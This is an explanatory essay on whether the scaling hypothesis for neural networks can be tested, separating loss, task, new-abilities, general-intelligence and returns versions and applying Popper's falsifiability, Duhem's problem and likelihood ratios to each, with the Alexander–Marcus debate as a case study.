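# Can the scaling hypothesis be tested? What would refute each version of it

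## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is a claim about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents. The mildest version is that these networks get better at their training tasks as developers make them larger and use more data and computing power. The boldest is that this growth will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields. People also use the name "scaling hypothesis" for several claims between the mildest and boldest versions.

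### How a language model learns

In a neural network, many simple arithmetic units pass numbers to one another along connections. The strengths of these connections are the network's parameters, or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To train it, developers feed it a passage, compare its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjust all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is always the next token in the passage.

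Loss is the score for this guessing game, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and 1 gives zero. Researchers average the loss over text they kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing. Some use natural logarithms and report nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

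Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes how a model's output changes as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. One that has learned letter and space frequencies needs about 5. Learning words and punctuation lowers this to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7. The late gains are numerically tiny. For example, a model that always knows whether "Janelle" takes "he" or "she" beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any human reader would notice the difference.

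*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a current textbook, lists three quantities that drive the loss down: model size, dataset size and training compute. Model size is the number of parameters, dataset size is the number of tokens, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Compute depends on the other two quantities, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³.

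Training a model to predict large amounts of data is called pretraining. Developers then put the model through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where they reward outputs they want and penalize those they don't. Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. A "reasoning" model uses a lot of it because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. Someone who says that scaling is working, or has stopped working, may therefore be referring to more compute for pretraining, post-training or inference.

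### What a power law is

Kaplan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, so long as the other two were not holding the model back. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For compute, with the model size chosen well for each budget, their formula was

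L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that they fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, which is about 0.89. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats. With ten times the compute its successor should reach 2.67, with a hundred times 2.38, and with a thousand times 2.12. Halving the loss to 1.50 takes about a million times the compute. The curve is very regular and also very expensive.

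Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trend at the upper end of their range but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so later formulas usually include a floor, L(C) = E + a / C^α, where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law, though the word "law" is somewhat too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may break down beyond the measured range.

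### Two texts, one pair of labels

Gwern was responding to GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and broadly similar in design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. Gwern took this as support for an old minority view in the field and called that view the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, such as self-attention (the mechanism in GPT-3 that weighs how much each earlier word matters for the next one), they "can simply train ever larger" networks. On this view, more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on so many tasks and so much data. Gwern compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

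Gwern attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, then OpenAI's main rival. On this view, AGI still requires researchers to find the right algorithms, in effect by copying the mammalian brain module by module. Large amounts of compute help with the search, and each module will scale once somebody has invented it. This description of DeepMind quickly went out of date. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern already listed DeepMind and Google Brain among the laboratories that were prioritizing scale.

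Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use the same two words for something else. Their weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law in compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge, unexpectedly, as the loss falls. (They argue that observation could refute the first and not the second.)

It is easy to go wrong by applying a verdict on one text's hypotheses to the other's. Good loss curves support Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak hypothesis but not Gwern's, which is a forecast that present algorithms will fall short. Gwern's weak and strong hypotheses are also incompatible, since the needed algorithms either already exist or don't, whereas Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong hypothesis assumes the falling loss described in their weak one and adds a claim about abilities. Their strong hypothesis doesn't mention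 general intelligence, which is the central subject of Gwern's.

Usage has not settled since. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines the "strong form" as the claim that the structure of general intelligence is latent in large and diverse datasets and that a large enough model will extract it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states the hypothesis without a label such as "strong" and adds that scale may work "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". Sarma and colleagues' "scaling maximalists" also allow for better algorithms, but regard them as incidental compared with more compute. If a laboratory reaches AGI with a thousand times the compute and a dozen new techniques, the result could be credited to scaling under the looser wordings, but might not be under a strict reading of Gwern's.

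### Five versions

Plainer names avoid the trouble.

| Version | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss keeps falling along a stated curve as compute grows over a stated range | "From 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, each tenfold increase in compute will cut this model family's loss by 11 percent." |
| Task | Performance on named tasks rises predictably with scale | "With 1,000 times the compute, the model will solve two thirds of these programming problems." |
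| New-abilities | Larger models will keep gaining new abilities, with no word on which or when | "The next generation will do things that nobody expects." |
| General-intelligence | Scaling up present methods is enough to reach general intelligence | "We already have the methods for AGI, and the rest is compute." |
| Returns | The next large increase in compute will be worth its cost | "A $5 billion training run will earn back more than $5 billion." |

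Kaplan and colleagues' formula fully states a loss version of the scaling hypothesis. It includes an exponent, and they reported that the relation held over a range of eight orders of magnitude of compute.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a good example of the task version. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of its problems by extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They fitted the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, which fell approximately as a power law in compute, much as loss does. The report adds that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale, so the trend describes the average rather than each problem.

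The new-abilities version is the claim that further scaling would bring more emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. It goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines emergence this way and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper leaves open whether further scaling would bring more of them.

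Nando de Freitas, then an executive at DeepMind, stated the general-intelligence version compactly in a May 2022 tweet, "It's all about scale now!" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who opposes the view, quoted the line in a newsletter later that year and reported that the view was usually called "scaling maximalism." De Freitas's claim is unbounded because it includes neither an amount of compute nor a date. A bounded version would be "Present methods will reach AGI with 10²⁹ operations of training compute, by the end of 2032."

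The returns version concerns financial returns, and it can fail even if the loss version holds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. The report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws. Companies drop products for many reasons, so one withdrawal proves little about returns in general. But it illustrates that scaling laws predict a technical measure, which is different from what customers pay for.

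### Why the first three versions do not add up to the fourth

Discussions of scaling often slide from a clean loss curve to a conclusion about AGI. The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, split that slide into four steps:

1. Loss will go on falling with more compute and data, and no new ideas will be necessary.
2. The fall could continue all the way down to the true randomness of text, with every pattern accounted for.
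3. A model that had captured every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on advanced mathematics, say, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way for any of this to matter.

The loss version covers only the first step. nost accepted the first three steps but not the fourth, because where a curve ends up doesn't determine how soon it gets there. Somebody will pay for ten times the compute to get a noticeable gain in intelligence, but nobody will ever pay for 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities that people care about might even depend on the last reductions in loss above the floor, which could be too small to measure. Gwern's pronoun example makes this worry concrete, since real understanding can lower the loss by only hundredths of a bit, and on Kaplan and colleagues' curve each further cut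 in loss takes steeply more compute.

Gwern had shared this doubt. The argument that perfect prediction requires understanding was "logically impeccable", Gwern wrote, but unconvincing, because training might need more text than exists, or the architecture might stall at poor performance. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. nost thought this put too much weight on one comparison, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and expected that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast looks badly wrong now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, although those were reasoning systems, so the result is not entirely due to larger pretraining runs. But even if nost's forecast was wrong, the fourth step still does not follow logically from the third.

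The loss version does not imply the task version. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes large models as having predictable loss over a broad range of text but unpredictable specific capabilities. Loss is an average, so it can fall smoothly while its components change abruptly.

Even if the task version is also true, it covers only the tasks on somebody's list, and general intelligence includes whatever the list leaves out. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* argues that the scaling curves are real and that scale extends the range of tasks a system can handle, but that the result is "broader narrow intelligence", still dependent on human design choices. Better scores on named tasks do not rule out this diagnosis, though one can still reject it.

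The new-abilities version falls short for the simpler reason that a collection can grow forever without including a particular item, as the list of even numbers never includes 7. Models might gain a surprising new skill every year but never, for example, the ability to learn a job over several months as a new employee does.

Sarma and colleagues similarly separate the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains from the question of whether those gains will be sufficient for AGI, or, in their words, whether the trajectory "is pointed at the right destination". There is plenty of evidence on the first question. It bears on the second only with a further argument about what general intelligence is, and people who agree about every scaling curve disagree about what general intelligence is.

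### Falsifiability and risky predictions

The standard of testability used here comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found them slightly out of place, as Einstein's theory of gravitation required. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) was impressed by how risky this prediction was. Without the shift, the theory would have been refuted, and before Einstein everyone would have expected a different result. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory ran no such risk, because it could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something that observers could in principle see. He also concluded that a success counts in a theory's favor only if the prediction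 could easily have failed and people without the theory would not have made it. By that standard, "next year's models will score higher" is a poor test of scaling, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Popper also wanted the parties to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. In practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains, he accepted that one contrary result is never enough, because measurements can be faulty. Predictions also usually depend on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the training data were good or that a test measures the intended ability, and a defender can always blame one of these when the prediction fails. Popper thought that a theory's admirers could always rescue it this way, but that each ad hoc rescue lowered its scientific standing.

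## Which versions can be refuted, and by what

Whether a claim can be refuted, and by what, depends partly on its logical form. "All ravens are black" is a universal claim. A single white raven refutes it, as Buchholz and Raidl (2022) explain in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, but no number of black ravens can prove it. "There is a unicorn" is an existence claim. One unicorn would prove it, but a failed search shows only that there were none where people looked.

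### "Some amount of compute is enough"

If no compute limit is specified, the general-intelligence version is the claim that present methods would produce AGI with some amount of training compute. If a model trained with 10²⁷ operations falls short, 10²⁸ could still be enough, and if that fails too, 10²⁹ could be. No finite number of failures can therefore refute the claim, though one success would verify it. Gwern partly acknowledged this in 2020 by describing the hypothesis as "difficult to prove in advance rather than as a fait accompli".

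Popper invented an extreme example of such a claim, quoted in the online discussion *Karl Popper summoning demons*. It says that some sequence of Latin verses makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. Finding the verses would verify the claim, but no number of failures could refute it, because there are always more verses to try and more ways to recite them. "Enough compute, used in the right way" has the same form. The resemblance is only logical, since larger models have a record of improvement and Popper's example has no evidence behind it. An untestable claim can also be true and useful. Popper thought that nearly all scientific theories started out as myths and became testable later.

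The skeptic's slogan, "scaling up present methods will never be enough", is universal, so one AGI built by scaling would refute it, but no series of disappointing models could verify it. By Popper's standard, this makes it more scientific than the optimist's slogan, which cannot be refuted, but the difference comes from the wording and is not evidence about who is right. It is also of little practical help, because neither slogan will be refuted as long as nobody has built an AGI.

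The optimist's claim can be refuted if it specifies a compute budget, a date, a fixed method and a measure of success. One such claim would be that a transformer that learns by next-token prediction and then reinforcement learning, with at most 10²⁹ operations in total, will pass a particular set of month-long work assignments by the end of 2032. Without a budget, a failure leaves open that the next model might succeed, and without a date, the test may never come. If the method isn't fixed, people can credit scaling with gains that came from a new algorithm. Without a measure, the two sides will argue about whether the system counts as AGI.

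If the largest training run by 2033 has used only 10²⁸ operations, the forecast above is false, but nobody has tested whether 10²⁹ would have been enough. Investors may have lost interest. A forecaster who wants to test only scaling should make the claim conditional ("if someone trains such a model with 10²⁹ operations, it will pass") and void the bet if nobody does so by the deadline.

Adding limits to a prediction does not necessarily make it risky. "AGI by the year 3000, with 10⁶⁰ operations" limits both compute and time, but nobody alive today will see whether it fails.

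### One curve for all models, or a curve for each

Some claims mix the two forms. The philosopher John Watkins called them "all-and-some" statements, with the example "For every metal there is a melting point." Watkins argued that observation could neither refute nor verify them. A metal that has not melted may melt at a higher temperature, and there are always more metals to check. Faith in scaling is often stated in this form: for every task people can do, there is a scale at which a model can do it. The new-abilities version also has this form, since it holds that for every model there is a larger one with a new ability.

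In *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, Mongin (1986) showed that Watkins's rule was too sweeping. Watkins knew that limits such as "a melting point between 80° C and 80.5° C" make all-and-some statements refutable, but some claims containing "there is" are refutable without such limits. Mongin takes an example from the economist Herbert Simon: there is a constant k such that y = kx for every observation. The first observation fixes k, and the second can refute the claim. If the order is reversed, so that for every observation there is a k such that y = kx, the claim is empty because each observation gets its own k.

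Simon's example shows why the loss version can be refuted even though its constants come from the data. Invented losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36 nats at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations fit a power law with a floor of 2.00 exactly, because the distance above the floor shrinks by 40 percent each time, from 1.00 to 0.60 to 0.36. The curve therefore predicts a loss of about 2.22 for a fourth model at 10²³, and a loss of 2.34 would refute it. Researchers may then fit a new curve to all four points, but if they do this after every miss and still say that "the scaling law holds", they have replaced Simon's first claim with the empty one.

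A formula with fewer adjustable constants is easier to refute. Popper's example, which Buchholz and Raidl discuss, was that a straight line rules out more than a parabola because straight lines are special cases of parabolas. Similarly, a power law without a floor is the special case with a floor of zero. Two models are enough to fix its constants. Given the invented losses of 3.00 and 2.60, it predicts 2.25 for the third model, so that model's loss of 2.36 already counts against it.

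### Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin begin by asking why anyone cares about loss. To predict held-out text well, a network must have found compact regularities in its training data. Many researchers infer that the most compact regularities amount to a model of the process that produced the text, and they expect new abilities to follow. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis. They cite Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued that a model can predict text well only if it understands the reality behind the text.

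They find the loss claim easy to falsify, since a curve that flattened would refute it. They put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35. Taken literally, this was false from the beginning, because Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute was 0.050. Nobody would conclude from this that scaling laws have failed, but it shows why a claim should state which quantity its exponent describes.

The paper also calls the loss claim uninteresting by itself, because few people would mind a broken scaling law if lower loss had nothing to do with ability. This is slightly too harsh, since engineers use the same laws to choose model and dataset sizes before an expensive training run, as the paper describes. But most of the public argument is about abilities.

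Some researchers single out the emergence claim, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls, as unfalsifiable. Following other researchers, they describe emergent abilities as sharp, going from almost undetectable to almost perfect over a short range of scale, and unpredictable, in that nobody can easily tell in advance when this will happen. If the hypothesis includes the idea that nobody knows which abilities will appear or when, it doesn't predict any particular ability at any particular scale, so no observation can contradict it. Cognitive scientists also talk about emergence, but they start from abilities that people are known to have, such as language, and propose rival explanations that evidence can tell apart.

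Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add two complaints about measurement. One is that a sudden jump may come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 70 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, the figure is 60 percent. A test that accepts only perfect answers would show a leap, while a test that gives credit for each digit would show steady progress. (Studies of emergent abilities have found this effect in real models.)

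The other complaint is about validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests. Psychologists trust human intelligence tests partly because scores on different tests correlate, which suggests a common faculty behind them. They often also have an account of what a faculty is for. For example, apes that cooperate and compete benefit from understanding other minds, so it makes sense to test for that. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no comparable account for language models, and they dismiss reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 as "effectively meaningless". They don't conclude that machines lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

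They recommend that researchers develop a theory that predicts which abilities appear at which scales, use a mixture of metrics, and preregister their studies by publicly committing to their predictions and analysis before they see the results.

### How much of the hypothesis the argument hits

The argument works against anyone who says only that larger models will surprise us, but it works less well against a forecaster who names an ability and a scale. Even if extrapolating from smaller models doesn't help, the forecaster can choose these on other grounds, perhaps just a hunch, and turn out to be wrong. One well-documented advance prediction of a sharp jump would also refute the claim that such jumps are always unpredictable.

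Advocates of scaling have made both kinds of claim, sometimes in the same text. Gwern asked "How do we predict what emerges when?" and gave no answer, but also estimated from the graphs that many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common sense, would be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. This estimate is loose because it gives no score or amount of training data, but it specifies a test and a model size.

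Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, made a much more precise claim of this kind. They used about 7,000 model checkpoints and six benchmarks to estimate the score that a developer could attain with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark, they fitted a boundary near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute, using earlier models, and checked it against later ones. On four of the six tasks, the share of later models under the boundary was within 2 percent of the intended share. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept moving up, so a fixed relation between pretraining compute and attainable score failed there. This failure doesn't count against AI progress, since the models did better than the old curve allowed, but it shows that the claim can be refuted by results in either direction,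 as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked.

Their argument therefore shows that the new-abilities version, as people usually word it, can't be refuted, but it doesn't apply to the task version. The unbounded general-intelligence version is also irrefutable, but because it is an existence claim, not because of surprise.

The complaint about validity applies to the task version too, but the evidence on it has changed since 2024. Newer studies have found widespread correlations among machine tests, although Rushing and Gomez-Lavin thought it hard to find tests that correlate well enough. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found positive correlations between every pair of six major benchmarks, but the correlation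 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04.

Benchmark scores often correlate regardless of what the tests are meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measure different things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often they did not. One well-known measure of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers the partial explanation that the general factor in such data is often a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so scores on nearly all tests correlate. This is good evidence that scale raises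 test scores broadly, but weaker evidence that it raises something like human general intelligence, because anything else that grows with size, including memory for leaked test questions, would produce a similar pattern.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) includes preregistered predictions that were reasonably accurate for models released after the paper's first version. The best predictions used a few summary measures of other benchmark scores, and they were more accurate than predictions based on training compute. The results are therefore stronger evidence that performance is predictable than that compute alone predicts it.

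A test of scaling could borrow its method from *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), which addresses the separate problem of researchers who try many setups and report the one they like. The paper fixed its protocol, along with rules for which future models would count, on March 25, 2026. Those models did not exist yet, so nobody could have seen the results beforehand. The first eligible release served as the confirmatory test, and five later ones served as follow-ups.

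### When a prediction fails, what is to blame?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that every experiment tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that if a prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the failure does not show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this to all knowledge and held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs.

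Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained them.

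Suppose someone predicts that ten times the compute will raise a model's score on a mathematics test from 40 to 80 percent, and the new model scores 42 percent. The prediction depended on at least four auxiliary assumptions.

Testing the scaling hypothesis involves assuming that the training data were adequate. Beren (2026) points out in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a post based on practical experience of training models, that a model learns its dataset, which is not necessarily what its developers want it to learn. Web text contains a little mathematics and a lot of gossip and forum posts. At first, getting better at predicting all of this text also helps with mathematics, but at larger scales further improvement helps very little with difficult problems. A low score might therefore mean that the mixture of data was wrong for the test.

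The training must also have been sound. Beren lists an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, infrastructure that works at scale, and an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that can keep reducing the loss, which many optimizers cannot do. The loss version can be used to check the training, because a model whose loss is close to the predicted curve probably had no serious training fault.

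A badly worded prompt can also hide an ability that the model has. Gwern defended GPT-3 on these grounds, saying its benchmark results were "sabotaged by bad prompts" and by the way the model splits text into tokens.

The last assumption is that the benchmark is valid. Kearns describes errors in answer keys and studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted scores. Invalid benchmarks can also make a model look too good, especially when the test questions were in its training data. Skeptics can therefore explain away a model's success by blaming the benchmark, much as optimists blame bad prompts for a failure.

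Buchholz and Raidl summarize the philosopher Imre Lakatos's way of separating good excuses from bad ones. A new auxiliary assumption is acceptable if it adds something testable rather than merely reinterpreting the failure. Gwern's excuse about prompts is acceptable because it implies that better prompts will raise the same model's score, which anyone with access can test. The excuse "There must have been something wrong with the data" is not acceptable until someone says what was wrong and what would happen if developers fixed it.

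### A worked example with invented numbers

Even when the auxiliary assumptions hold, scores are noisy, and sensible forecasts include a margin of error. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's account does not directly extend to such probabilistic claims, which make some results unlikely without ruling them out. Likelihoods are more useful here. The likelihood of a view is the probability it assigned in advance to the result that occurred.

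All the numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 40 percent on a fixed test, and its developers are about to train a successor with ten times the compute. On the steep view the successor will score about 80, and on the flat view about 45. Both sides express their uncertainty as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so each expects the score to be within 10 points of its forecast about two thirds of the time. The table gives the probability of each exact score, to the nearest percentage point.

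| Score | Probability on the steep view | Probability on the flat view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 3.9% | 0.017% | About 230 to 1 for the steep view |
| 60 | 0.54% | 1.3% | About 2.4 to 1 for the flat view |
| 42 | 0.003% | 3.8% | About 1,300 to 1 for the flat view |

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would be over 99 percent confident in the steep view after a 78, and equally confident in the flat view after a 42. After a 60, the same person would still give the steep view about a 29 percent chance. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favor of the steep view would still favor it after a 60, at nearly 4 to 1.

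A score of 60 fits neither forecast well, since it is 20 points below the steep view's 80 and 15 points above the flat view's 45. Optimists might still claim it as support because the score rose by half, and skeptics might do the same because it fell so far short of 80. A third view that had predicted 60, with the same margin of error, would be favored over the steep view by a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1 and over the flat view by about 3 to 1. A likelihood ratio compares only views that someone has proposed, so the steep and flat views may both be wrong even if the ratio between them favors one.

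A vague forecast is harder to refute, but it also gains less support when it succeeds. If the optimists had doubled their standard deviation to 20 points, a score of 42 would count against them by only about 12 to 1, instead of 1,300 to 1. But a score of 78 would favor them by only about 115 to 1, half the original ratio. Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail, and likelihoods measure how much support a forecaster gives up by using it.

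The same arithmetic can account for Duhem's problem. Suppose the margins are again 10 points, and both sides agree beforehand that there is a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in the training or the test, and that a fault would make any score from 0 to 100 about equally likely. A score of 42 now favors the flat view by only about 34 to 1. Someone who still holds the steep view should be about 97 percent sure that there was a fault. That is a legitimate response, but it commits them to predicting that a careful check will probably find one. If the check clearly rules out a fault, the ratio goes back up to 1,300 to 1.

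### What would refute each version

The returns version is logically simpler than the others because it only concerns whether one particular increase in compute is worth it. It becomes refutable once someone specifies the cost, the kind of return and the period. Testing it is still hard because a laboratory's revenue may rise after a large training run for other reasons, such as better marketing or a cheaper product. A fair test therefore needs an estimate of what the laboratory would have earned without the larger model. If the return is scientific knowledge or military advantage, revenue is the wrong measure.

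The new-abilities version needs the most rewording before it can be tested. Almost any new model can do something that its predecessor couldn't, if people search long enough, so a prediction of "some new ability" is too easy to satisfy. A testable version would list abilities that present models lack, set a pass mark for each, and specify the minimum number that the next model must gain.

The table includes the skeptic's slogan for comparison. Each refutation holds only if checks have found no fault in the data, training, prompts or test. Participants in the debate have proposed more specific criteria.

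| Version | What it forbids | What its supporters must state first | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss off the stated curve, within the stated range | The formula and its constants, the range of compute, the training data and held-out text, and a margin of error | Models within the range that repeatedly miss the curve by more than the margin |
| Task | Scores outside the predicted band | The test, the prompts, the scoring rule, the amount of compute and the band | A score clearly outside the band |
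| New-abilities | Nothing, in its usual wording | A list of abilities, a pass mark for each, the increase in compute and the minimum number of gains | A model with that much more compute that gains fewer abilities than the minimum |
| General-intelligence, unbounded | Nothing | A budget and a date, which would turn it into the bounded version | Nothing, though one success would verify it |
| General-intelligence, bounded | Failure to reach AGI within the budget and by the date | The budget, the date, the method and a test for AGI | A model that uses the full budget and the stated method by the date and still fails the test |
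| Returns | A next increase that costs more than it brings in | The size and cost of the increase, what counts as a return, and the period | Returns below the cost at the end of the period |
| "Scaling will never be enough" | Any AGI built by scaling up present methods | What counts as a present method, and a test for AGI | One such system |

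## The defence that models are not yet large enough

When a model fails a test, an advocate of scaling can reply that it was too small and that a larger one will pass. The advocate is then rejecting the auxiliary assumption that the model was large enough for the test to be fair. The reply is sometimes correct, since GPT-3 could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't. But the unbounded general-intelligence version of the hypothesis sets no limit on compute, so its advocates can give the same reply after every failure, however large the model.

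### The exchange between Alexander and Marcus

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then the addition of a third, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in learning from data alone, and said the experiment had so far failed.

*My Bet* describes a test from June 2022 in which the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. It passed between five and seven of the nine, depending on how strictly one marked, and scored four and a half on the six. Alexander inferred that such failures usually disappear within a year or two, when the next model comes out.

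In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus passed on an objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the new model failed prompts the old one had passed. Because the models' answers are partly random, such a retest can also show a gain where there is none. Suppose a model gets each of 100 prompts right 60 percent of the time. It will fail about 40 on the first run and pass about 24 of those on a retest, although it hasn't improved. When Davis reran the full set of questions, he found a much smaller gain and some answers that had become worse. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-3 was also a poor test of the effect of size. Alexander described the newer one as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback.

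Alexander made his better argument in a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to convert brain function into parameters. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander could not see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized system would fail.

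Models this small would probably have failed whether or not scaling eventually works, so their failures are weak evidence for either view. The upward trend is more informative. Alexander asked why later models should stop short of 100 percent if GPT-2 solved 20 percent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40 percent. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Few people would take the child's mistakes as evidence that five-year-olds lack a component of the mind that adults have.

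The argument from size also limits what optimists can claim, since a model 1,000 times too small is weak evidence about brain-sized models either way. Alexander seems to have accepted this, as he described himself as "close to 50-50" on whether abilities such as modeling the world would develop from scale in this way.

Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answered that he had claimed to have evidence, not proof. The scaling hypothesis had received "a really good look", he wrote, and very few projects of any kind had ever had more money. This is a reasonable point. A drug that fails several well-run trials loses credibility even if nobody has tried a higher dose. Marcus also cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors, which had just shown that larger models did better on many tasks but not on all. Where the curve is flat, Alexander has no trend to extrapolate. (A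 flat curve isn't conclusive either, because performance on some tasks fell with size and then recovered in still larger models.)

The weak point in Marcus's reply is that it measures the trial in money. A budget can be very large by historical standards and still be far smaller than the hypothesis requires. Marcus wrote in 2020 that billions of dollars had gone into systems like GPT-2, but Gwern estimated that the compute for GPT-3 cost only a few million. Spending has since grown greatly, and Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated the total investment at around half a trillion dollars. However, that money also paid for new methods, so the resulting successes and failures are not a clean test of scale.

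Alexander and Marcus disagreed less than their tone suggests. Alexander gave a 60 percent chance that AGI would need at least one more paradigm shift, and Marcus gave 90 percent. In odds, that is 1.5 to 1 against 9 to 1, so a single result six times as likely if another shift is needed than if it isn't would have raised Alexander's estimate to Marcus's.

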